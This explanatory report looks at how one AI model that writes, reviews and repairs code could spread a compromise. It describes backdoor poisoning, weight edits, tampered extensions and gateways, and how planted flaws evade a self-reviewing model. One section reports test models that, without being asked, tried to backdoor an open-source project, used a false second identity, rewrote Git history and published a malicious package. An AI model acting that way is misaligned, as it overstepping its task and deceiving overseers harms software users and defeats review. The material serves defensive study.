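# One AI model that writes, reviews and repairs code: how a single compromise could spread and what would limit it

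## How one model came to write, check and repair the same code

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, which include a great deal of computer code. Programmers first used the models to finish a line or draft a short function. By 2025 companies were selling versions that could change a whole program from an instruction in plain English. The models also proved useful for reading code, so many organisations now use them to look for mistakes in proposed changes, search existing software for security holes and fix those they find. Often one model does all of this, so tampering with the model, or with the software that delivers it, can affect both the code that goes in and the checks that ought to catch the problem.

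A *code model* is a language model that people use to write, review or repair software. A code model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and submit changes itself is a *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions, and an attacker can target it without tampering with the model.

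A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. A *backdoor in code* is a vulnerability or hidden access route that someone put there on purpose. A *backdoored model* behaves normally until a chosen condition, the *trigger*, appears (such as a word, a date or a particular user), and then does what an attacker trained it to do. A backdoored model may write clean code for years, and a model with no backdoor can still write a backdoor into code if a dishonest employee asks for one in innocent-sounding terms.

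### One change to a payment service

Suppose a company handles card payments for online shops. The shops can already refund a whole order, but they also want to refund part of one, say €30 of an €80 purchase. A developer asks a coding agent to add this feature.

The agent reads the existing program, edits several files, writes tests for the new feature and runs them. It then opens a *pull request*, the standard way to propose a change so that others can review it before it is added to, or "merged" into, the main program. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, by Kumari, describes current agents as working in much the same way. At this point the company is trusting the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and trusting the harness to have passed on the request unaltered. Its evidence is that the code passed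 tests the agent wrote. For the weights, it has the provider's reputation and its own good experience so far, which would have been the same with a backdoored model whose trigger had not yet appeared.

Next, a code model reviews the pull request and comments on anything that looks wrong. The company trusts it to notice and report serious flaws. There is some evidence that it can notice them. Anthropic runs a reviewer of this kind on its own code, and estimates in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed those bugs. But the bugs behind the incidents were presumably all accidents, so the estimate doesn't show how the reviewer would treat a flaw that someone had planted.

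A person usually has to approve the change as well, and how much that adds depends on the person. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Raida and Hou sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that in 78.9% of them, a single developer had read, fixed and merged the code. In a survey of 377 engineers and team leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 58% said they understand the general intent of AI-written code without following all the details, according to Inc. Russia.

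After the merge, a model-based scanner audits the whole program. GitHub, which hosts a large part of the world's software, now offers such scans alongside its coding agents, according to El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026). Suppose the scanner reports that two refund requests arriving at almost the same moment can both pass the balance check, so that a shop could pay back more than the customer spent. Anyone at the company can confirm this on a test copy of the service. A report of no flaws would be much harder to confirm, because the company's only evidence that the scanner had missed nothing would be its record of finding flaws that people already knew about.

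Finally, an agent takes the scanner's report, rewrites the balance check and opens another pull request. The company trusts this repair to fix the flaw without adding another because the tests still pass and the scanner no longer reports the flaw. The company's build system then turns the merged code into the running service, and the shops get their partial refunds.

Because one model handles all four steps, most of the evidence that it is trustworthy comes from the model itself. The exceptions are the human approval and any tests the model did not write. If unrelated suppliers handled the steps, each would be vouching for another's work.

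### Trust and failure are separate weaknesses

A *single point of trust* is a component that the rest of a system relies on to be honest, with nothing to check that it is. A *single point of failure* is a component whose fault or absence stops or damages everything that depends on it. People often confuse the two, but the payment company could have one without the other.

Suppose one model writes all the company's code and does nothing else, while experienced people check every change against their own tests. The model is a single point of failure, because development stops if the provider has an outage, but the company does not rely on the model's honesty. Now suppose developers write and review the code by hand, a model-based scanner audits it every night, and everyone accepts a clean report as final. Refunds and releases would continue without the scanner, and a scanner that gave false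 reports would not add flaws to the code. But the scanner is a single point of trust, because if the developers miss a flaw and the scanner does not report it, no later check will catch it.

The remedies also differ. A contract with a standby provider protects against an outage, but it doesn't solve the trust problem if the company trusts whichever model is running without checking its work. A company that gives one model all four jobs has both weaknesses. The model can introduce a fault when it writes code and let it through when it reviews that code, and an outage would stop the repair of a security hole that attackers were already using.

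### How much code models write

The highest figures come from AI companies' counts of their own code. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, 2026). The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Anthropic put Claude's share of the lines merged into its codebase at more than 80% in May 2026.

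Anthropic's leaders had earlier said publicly that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a figure that included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed it. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company now claims that Claude made more than 90% of "contributions" in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic does not define a contribution in the filing and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The 80% and 90% figures may therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is a poor guide to growth.

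The data for everybody else is less complete, and the broadest comes from GitHub. Agents produced the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub calls this a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. The figure measures proposed changes rather than lines of code, and it comes from a company that sells coding agents.

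Academic estimates are lower, partly because their data are older. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on GitHub at about 29% in the United States and less elsewhere. Robbes and Matricon (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had used one. The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), looked only at newly created projects and found that agents were ubiquitous and had built a large proportion of the projects almost entirely. The *Science* figure is the closest of these to an independent measure of how much code models write, but it was published in January 2026, before the jump that GitHub recorded, and is probably too low by now.

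### Why the checking moved to models as well

More code means more to review. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Chen and Stratton at Harvard studied work records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, and the average time from proposing a change to merging it rose from about 7 days to 10.5. Anthropic also reports that human review is a bottleneck in its own work. An obvious solution is a model that reads a pull request in minutes, and a company's existing AI supplier usually offers one.

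Adoption is wide but still fairly shallow. In the Harvard data 95% of the companies had coding agents and 80% used some AI review, yet AI left only 23.3% of the review comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. (A further figure from the study, 10.8% of merge requests, is best left alone: UA.News attributes those requests to agents, while Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) has AI merely taking part in them.)

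The LeadDev survey gives the most direct evidence of one system both writing and checking code. Inc. Russia reports that about 47% of respondents said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote, and 82% said people still check most or all AI-written code by hand. The same system therefore writes and checks code at many companies, but usually a person checks it too. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure that includes repair. At Anthropic, Claude is documented in all three roles. It writes most of the company's code, a Claude reviewer reads the changes before they merge, and in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, supervised by a single engineer.

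Developers have few suppliers to choose from. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that 39% used Claude Code, 21% GitHub Copilot, 17% ChatGPT, 16% Codex and 16% the Claude chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI make four of those five products. Rojas adds that two companies receive the large majority of enterprise spending on coding tools.

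GitHub's data suggest the opposite. Among Copilot users who chose their own model, 61% used more than one in September 2026, and no single model received a quarter of the requests, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Both findings can be true because Copilot offers many companies' models, so its users have more variety available than someone who works in Claude Code all day. GitHub also counted models rather than suppliers, and three of the popular models that @IT lists are versions of Claude. How independent those three are of one another depends on how much of their training they share.

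### The worry, and the case for one strong model

In *AI monocultures*, Itamar Friedman compares this arrangement to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. He also borrows the finance rule that the person who initiates a payment should not be the one who approves it. Friedman runs Qodo, a company that sells code-review tools, and he offers analogies rather than measurements, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A model may miss in review the same kind of mistake it makes when writing code. Tampering is more serious. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats insecure code from models and attacks on the models themselves as separate categories of risk. When one model fills every role, the two risks combine, because an attack on the model can both produce insecure code and suppress the warning about it.

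A model reviewer may also make people less careful. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a finding by TestMu AI, a software-testing company, that 29% of teams using a model as judge ship code they do not understand, compared with 15% of other teams. The causation could easily run the other way, since a team with more code than it can read would be especially likely to use a model.

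The case for a single strong model starts with how bad ordinary software is. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important systems, by Anthropic's count, that earlier checks had not removed. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) raise the possibility that AI tools will neutralise whole classes of vulnerability. (Aitel works at OpenAI, so both sides of this argument have commercial interests.) But Aitel and Geer are careful not to read too much into a count of flaws, because a flaw is only a hazard until an attacker can reach and use it, and removing a few flaws changes very little if software is dense with them.

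One strong model can find more flaws than several weaker ones combined, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the payment service contains 100 flaws, and one strong model finds 90 of them while three weaker models find 40 each. Even if the weaker models' misses are unrelated, a flaw escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so together they find about 78. It would take five such models to find more flaws than the strong one, and more if they tend to miss the same things. Every additional supplier is also another company with access to the code.

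That argument holds for ordinary mistakes but not for a planted flaw, because the strong model's 90 out of 100 is an average over flaws that nobody designed to escape a particular checker. An attacker who controls the model can make it write a specific flaw and then overlook that same flaw in review, so the chance that the model reports it is close to zero. A weak checker of unrelated origin, with its 40% chance of catching the flaw, would then be more useful than a second look from the strong model, unless the attacker had also tested the flaw against the weak checker.

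## How the model itself can be compromised

An attacker can control the payment company's model only if somebody changes its weights, either through the data it learns from or directly in the stored files. Developers build a model in stages, starting with *pretraining* on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. They then train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and uses tools. Some developers keep the finished weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet, which makes it *closed*. Others publish the weights as an *open-weight* model that anyone can download, run and alter.

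An outsider can tamper with pretraining data without breaking into anything, but has little control over the result. Editing the model's weights is far more reliable but requires access to the files. Nearly all the evidence on both methods comes from researchers who built backdoored models themselves. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* as a case of this kind of tampering in the wild, was also a demonstration, in which someone uploaded an altered model to a public site.

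### Pretraining data

*Data poisoning* means adding chosen examples to training data to change what a model does. In pretraining, the attacker only has to publish text where AI developers' web crawlers will collect it. The hard part is making the effect last, because the developer will also train the model on a lot of other material afterward.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive that. The researchers trained models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. The imagined attacker could only add those documents, and knew nothing about how the developer would train the model afterwards.

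The later training was clean and had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated good answers and correct commands. In preference training, it learned from pairs of safer and less safe replies. In reinforcement learning, it attempted command-line tasks and received a reward for getting them right. The resulting agent turned requests into computer commands. When the backdoor worked, the agent issued a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

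Hu and colleagues compared two types of trigger. An *everyday trigger* is ordinary text that occurs naturally in the target organisation's work. A *planted trigger* is an odd string that the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The table gives the success rates after all the training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Everyday trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Everyday trigger, single try | Planted trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Planted trigger, single try |
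|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline result, about 92%, is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an agent in real use will meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. On a single request, the chance that the largest model would issue the command was about one in two with the everyday trigger and one in 55 with the planted one.

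The planted trigger also worked quite well on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, the agent would issue the command at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²). It actually did so on 10.5%. An attacker who kept repeating the same request would therefore usually fail.

Later training barely weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the everyday trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The planted trigger succeeded on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. Both rates were lower straight after pretraining (the everyday trigger averaged 30.2%, with wide differences between runs), because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its requests. A developer that tested for the backdoor straight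 after pretraining might therefore miss it, and the clean training that followed would then make it work more often.

Ordinary testing would not have helped much either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line requests, the poisoned models never issued the attacker's command. The payment company cannot see the training data. The people who assemble it have the best chance of noticing the poisoned documents, but the more effective of the two kinds used in the experiment read like ordinary technical writing, which makes it hard to filter out.

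It is less clear how much text an attacker would need. In a collection of this size, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the largest model, but only with the planted trigger and with a single run for each amount. At the full amount, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. That fell to 0.8% with a tenth as much poison and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the text), a slight rise that the researchers attributed to noise. The test had 1,000 prompts, so 1.4% is about 14 of them. The everyday trigger was far more effective at the full amount and might also work better at these lower amounts, but the researchers did not test this.

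A better-known and much lower figure, around 250 poisoned documents, is probably a poor guide to what it would take to compromise a coding agent. Mada recounts that in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that this many could install a backdoor, and that the number stayed roughly constant regardless of model size. But that backdoor was much simpler, because it changed the text that a chatbot wrote. The one that Hu and colleagues planted had to carry over into an agent's actions, and it barely worked with ten times as many documents.

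For developers, the more important part of the 2025 result is that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant as the training data grew. If this also holds for agents, a developer cannot dilute the poison by collecting more clean text. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens throughout, so their experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

### Later training data

An attacker who can alter the later training data needs far fewer examples, because the datasets are smaller and less training follows. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned a backdoor from 1,500 examples, 15 of them poisoned. The trigger worked 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the run. Mada cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to compromise a code model.

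Access is harder to get, since developers usually choose this data privately. An attacker might hijack a code repository that the developer draws on (Mada thinks a single one could be enough), tamper with a public dataset or take a job writing training examples. The payment company could also introduce poisoned data itself if it further trained an open-weight model on its own code and a public dataset. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and ready-made poisoned models can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

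*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a backdoor from this stage can outlast safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. Clean safety training afterwards did not remove the backdoors.

The developer's staff are again the people who could notice the problem, and they have a better chance here. Someone who read all 1,500 of ProjectDiscovery's examples would probably wonder why 15 of the answers did not fit the requests, but nobody reads every example in a set of hundreds of thousands.

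### Altered copies of published models

Many people who use open-weight models download a copy that someone else has altered, perhaps to specialise it for a task or to stop it refusing requests. The publisher of that copy controlled its last round of training. Users often don't train it further, so a backdoor added in that round would not have to survive later training.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) took the role of a malicious publisher of coding models. They define the *attack success rate* as the probability that the model issues the attacker's chosen action, in a form the harness accepts, when the trigger is present. The *false-trigger rate* is the probability that it does so without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate, a false-trigger rate near zero and a model that is as good at its job as before. Fine-tuning could plant the backdoor but made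 the models worse at coding. The researchers then added a short round of reinforcement learning, which restored the models' performance and left the backdoor in place.

Their tests covered two models, three harnesses and three kinds of harm: stealing data, tampering with it and making it unavailable. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some backdoored models did better than the originals on standard benchmarks, so a company that chose its model by score could pick a compromised one. Syros and colleagues could also make the backdoor work across harnesses or tie it to a single one. A single-harness backdoor would presumably stay dormant if the payment company tested the model in one harness and then used it in another. The researchers add that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models.

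For less than $50, ProjectDiscovery altered a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, using 625 training examples, 125 of them poisoned. The altered model issued the attacker's command on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and responded correctly to all 50 without it. ProjectDiscovery also ran the model inside an unmodified copy of OpenAI's Codex, where it sent project credentials to the researchers once the trigger appeared.

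Mada's experiment comes closest to the payment company's situation, because he gave the models flaws to repair. Mada, who works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, altered five open-weight models from four companies, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The models were to add one harmless extra line when they repaired code from one well-known open-source project, and to make only the repair in any other code. The extra line appeared in every repair on the 613 prompts from the chosen project, including 463 about files that Mada had kept out of the training data, and in none on the 328 prompts with other code. All the repairs were correct.

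At the payment company, a model like this would fix the balance check, pass the tests and close the scanner's report, but it would also add code nobody asked for. Mada believes a reviewer who only checked whether the flaw was gone would approve the change, but he did not test this with any reviewers. His extra line was also an obvious marker, identical every time, which is easier for a model to learn than inventing a new vulnerability for each file.

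### Edits to stored weights

An attacker with access to the weight files may not need to train the model to compromise it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, altered an agent model with 8 billion parameters by changing about ten *neurons* (small units of calculation) that rarely activate in normal use. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the altered agent worked normally on a programming task for three turns, then issued the attacker's command when its trigger appeared. Papailiopoulos says that Claude worked out much of the technique by itself, so an attacker might not need much expertise.

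Microsoft calls the technique Lazarus and has not seen anyone use it in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). An attacker would need write access to the stored weights, which they could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that builds its own models and never downloads one from an unknown source could therefore still be attacked.

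Some newer models store part of what they have learned in large memory tables, which gives attackers another place to hide a change. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the memory component of a large open-weight Qwen model, or 0.019% of its parameters. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. The experiment did not involve flawed code, but it shows that a compromised model can pass a check that covers only the main body of its weights. This matters because some designs allow developers to distribute the memory separately.

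The most reliable way to find such edits is to compare the weights with the original. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, whereas an edit like Papailiopoulos's changes a few weights a lot. Microsoft also recommends asking advanced AI agents to look for suspicious edits, but there is less evidence that this works. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that experimental edits are easier to catch than edits an attacker has designed to get past the scanner.

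A different Microsoft tool looks for traces that poisoned training leaves behind, based on research presented in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and their output becomes much less varied when the trigger is present. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A model that wrote a different vulnerability for each program would therefore be harder to detect. The Lazarus edit would probably also be hard to detect, since it involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

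A company can compare a model with the original only if it knows which copy is the original. It needs *provenance*, verifiable evidence of where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish provenance before they test behaviour, in joint guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Cryptographic signing is the usual way to provide evidence of provenance.

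### A provider's own staff and systems

A signature proves that a file is the one the developer published, but it can't rule out that someone at the developer tampered with the model first. An employee with write access, or an intruder using an employee's account, could edit the weights or slip examples into the final round of training. Little or no later training would follow that might remove the change, and an insider might also know which tests the company runs before a release.

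This concern is inferred from the experiments rather than based on known incidents. Papailiopoulos needed only the ability to change the files, which some people and systems at any provider must have. How many of them could make a change without a colleague seeing it varies between companies, and customers have little means of finding out.

With a closed model, the payment company cannot compare weights or run a scanner, because it never receives the files. It can only watch how the model behaves, which won't reveal tampering until the trigger appears. The provider's security staff can keep copies from each stage of training, compare them, record who changed what and examine the model's internal workings. Fewer people could notice tampering with a closed model than with a popular open-weight one, but those few have the best tools for finding it.

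Publishing the weights doesn't fully solve the insider problem. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that outsiders can't compare the weights with a clean copy if the developer only ever released the backdoored version. Help Net Security reports a related concern from researchers at the security company F5 Labs, who say that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee the training process was sound.

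### When there is no attacker

A model that nobody has tampered with can also do harm by itself. The *software supply chain* is all the code, tools and services that go into a piece of software before it reaches its users, and a supply-chain attack compromises one of these to reach everyone who depends on it. In tests during 2026, models carried out or attempted such attacks without being asked.

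The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results that the UK AI Security Institute published in September. In the simulated tests, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to stop misuse of the model for hacking, were off.

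During testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When challenged, it used a false second identity and rewrote the Git history, the record of changes to the code. Anthropic also disclosed that, during a misconfigured evaluation, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package, a ready-made component for other programmers to install. The package ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

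These incidents show that a model can attempt a supply-chain attack without being backdoored or directed by an outsider. The open-source case is the most relevant to code review, because the model tried to plant a backdoor and then vouched for its own work under another name. A project that required two approvals but did not check who was behind them could have counted that as a second opinion.

These results are much weaker evidence about ordinary coding. The 29.2% figure comes from a simulated test without the usual filters, and a model building a routine feature has far less occasion to attack anything, so the figure should not be read as the chance that an agent sabotages a request for partial refunds. Two models are too few to show a trend, but the gap between them is a reason not to assume that newer models will behave better. The developers did have one advantage, since nobody had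 trained these models to hide the behaviour until a trigger appeared, and testers saw it.

### From small open models to closed frontier models

Most of the backdoor experiments used open-weight models much smaller than the models companies pay for. Size is probably no great obstacle to an attacker who can alter the weights. Mada got the same result with models of several designs, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters, and Fogel and colleagues succeeded with a model built for real use. There is little reason to think that the most capable closed models would be safe from someone who had their files. Those files are harder to reach, though, because only an insider or an intruder can change the weights of a closed model, whereas anyone can download an open-weight one.

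The risk from poisoned pretraining data is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack's success rate rose with every increase in size. But that trend is based on only three model sizes, and results varied widely between runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the everyday trigger worked on 24.4% to 83.5% of prompts, depending on the run.

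Their later training was also light by commercial standards. The reinforcement learning used 200 tasks that each needed a single command, while a major developer trains its coding agents on far longer and more varied tasks. Many developers also add an intermediate training stage with higher-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how that stage would affect the poisoning.

An attacker may also need more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. Dolma, an open collection of training text, contains three trillion tokens. To make up 0.1% of it, an attacker would need about 15 million documents of the length used in the experiment. That would be a very large operation, and people would probably notice it. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, as in the 2025 result, a small group could still carry out the attack. On present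 evidence, poisoning the pretraining data of a frontier coding agent is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

The larger gap is in what the backdoored models did. In the pretraining experiment, the agent only had to reproduce a fixed command. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about a coding agent that inserts subtle vulnerabilities suited to each program, but they leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could produce one. The *Sleeper Agents* models did write insecure code, but their developers had trained them to do it. Mada's models placed their extra line sensibly within each repair, but the line was always the same. Neither Mada nor Hu and colleagues asked the backdoored model to review its own output, so their success rates measure only how often the models planted a flaw, not whether they would report it.

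## How the tools around the model can be compromised

Even a model that has not been compromised can deliver an attacker's code. At the payment company, the developer's request for partial refunds passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model, and the answer passes back through most of them. The developer types the request into an *extension*, an add-on that connects the code editor to the agent. The harness adds standing instructions from the developer's account and from files stored with the project. Some companies also send everything through a *gateway*, a service that passes requests to a model and tracks costs. While it works, the agent reads the existing program, documentation and perhaps web pages. Someone who controls any of these can change the request, the material the model reads or the code the developer receives.

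An attack on the tools leaves the model's weights unchanged, so comparing them with the provider's release would not reveal it. Attacking the tools is also easier than poisoning the training data, because poisoned data has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. A stolen password or one altered download takes effect at once, and the attacker can change the instructions again a week later. Attacks on the tools have already reached working developers, while the evidence on backdoored models comes almost entirely from researchers.

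### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor is an AI code editor owned by SpaceX. Its users can install Anthropic's Claude Code as an extension from Cursor's own marketplace. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, the marketplace supplied a copy that an attacker had altered, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected.

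A careful developer would have had little reason for suspicion, because the attacker used Anthropic's real extension ID and the file contained the normal extension with some extra code at the start. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. He added that agents and automatic updates now install many of these extensions without a person choosing them.

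The extra code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the developer never used Claude Code that day. It tried to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, the standard system for logging in to another computer. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of permitted keys, opened a connection to the attacker's server and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent back details including the username and IP address, along with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or access keys. Calum Hall, who runs Phorion, the security company that analysed the file, told Help Net Security that the attacker could use the names alone to decide which machines to go after first.

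The remote login often failed because it needed the machine's SSH service to be running, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. On Macs, a faulty check also skipped the step that would have turned the service on, and on Windows the code relied on a program that a standard installation does not include, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*. The other parts still worked, so affected machines went on sending information until Cursor got the attacker's server shut down. They also kept the attacker's key, which uninstalling the extension did not remove. The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many received the file, and the attacker could probably log in to far fewer machines.

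Early accounts disagreed about where the altered copy came from. Phorion said it had found version 2.1.313 on Open VSX, an independent marketplace that Cursor and similar editors rely on, but Sharma disputed this the next day. Cursor published its own findings on 13 November (Le Monde Informatique, *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque*, 2026). It concluded that the attacker had put the altered copies directly into the cache from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads, and had not compromised Open VSX or Anthropic's own extension. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor had by then added version 2.1.312 to its warning. Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had broken into its systems, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

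The attacker reached the cache in several steps. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and Fireworks exposed it. The key gave access to files that Cursor shared with Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes these as records of past sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025, some of which still contained passwords and keys. The attacker used those to get into business software that Cursor used and found more credentials there, including some that customers had sent to the support team. Cursor noticed the intrusion, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker already had a credential that could publish to the marketplace.

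The session records are the part of this incident that is specific to coding agents. A developer may paste a password into a session, or let the agent read a file that contains one, and the password then stays in the record. Cursor could use these records for training because they came from users who had not turned on its Privacy Mode. By Cursor's count, the records exposed credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

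Most of this account comes from Cursor, which has an interest in tracing the trouble to a supplier, but Fireworks has acknowledged a breach. Inc. Russia reports that intruders entered Fireworks' development systems on 24 October through an outside cloud provider, and that the exposed data included customers' model weights and datasets. It does not report that anyone changed the weights. Still, the breach is worrying for anyone who relies on such a company to run a model, because an intruder who could also write to the weight files could make the kind of edit that Papailiopoulos demonstrated.

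If the developer's machine had checked the extension for a signature made with Anthropic's key, it would probably have detected the change, because the attacker controlled Cursor's cache but not Anthropic's release process. Checking that the download came from Cursor's marketplace would not have helped, because the altered extension came from there too.

### Gateways

Controlling a gateway gives an attacker more power than controlling one developer's editor. The gateway handles every request and answer, so the attacker could add a line to the requests or change the returned code for the whole company at once.

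In early 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway of this kind. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, citing research by the security company Wiz. The same group attacked Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. In both cases the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems. Thoughtworks does not report that they altered any model's answers, although a gateway would have been a good place to do so.

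If the payment company stopped relying on a model to audit its code and bought a conventional scanner instead, it would remove a single point of trust, but somebody could tamper with the scanner too, as the attack on Trivy shows.

### A user's account or browser

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks designed to change the code itself. They assume the attacker is an ordinary criminal who cannot touch the provider's systems, the training data or the weights, but has either the victim's ChatGPT password or a malicious extension in the victim's browser. The victim asks for code on the ChatGPT website and uses the result without much review. The researchers consider this more realistic than a backdoored model, because criminals already trade stolen passwords in bulk and malicious browser extensions have reached millions of people.

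The first attack uses Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting that adds a user's standing preferences to every prompt. An attacker who logs in to the user's account can add instructions that would make the real ChatGPT write vulnerable code. In June 2025, Ryu and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent no alert about a change to the setting, even one made from a computer on another continent. The user could discover the change only by opening the settings page.

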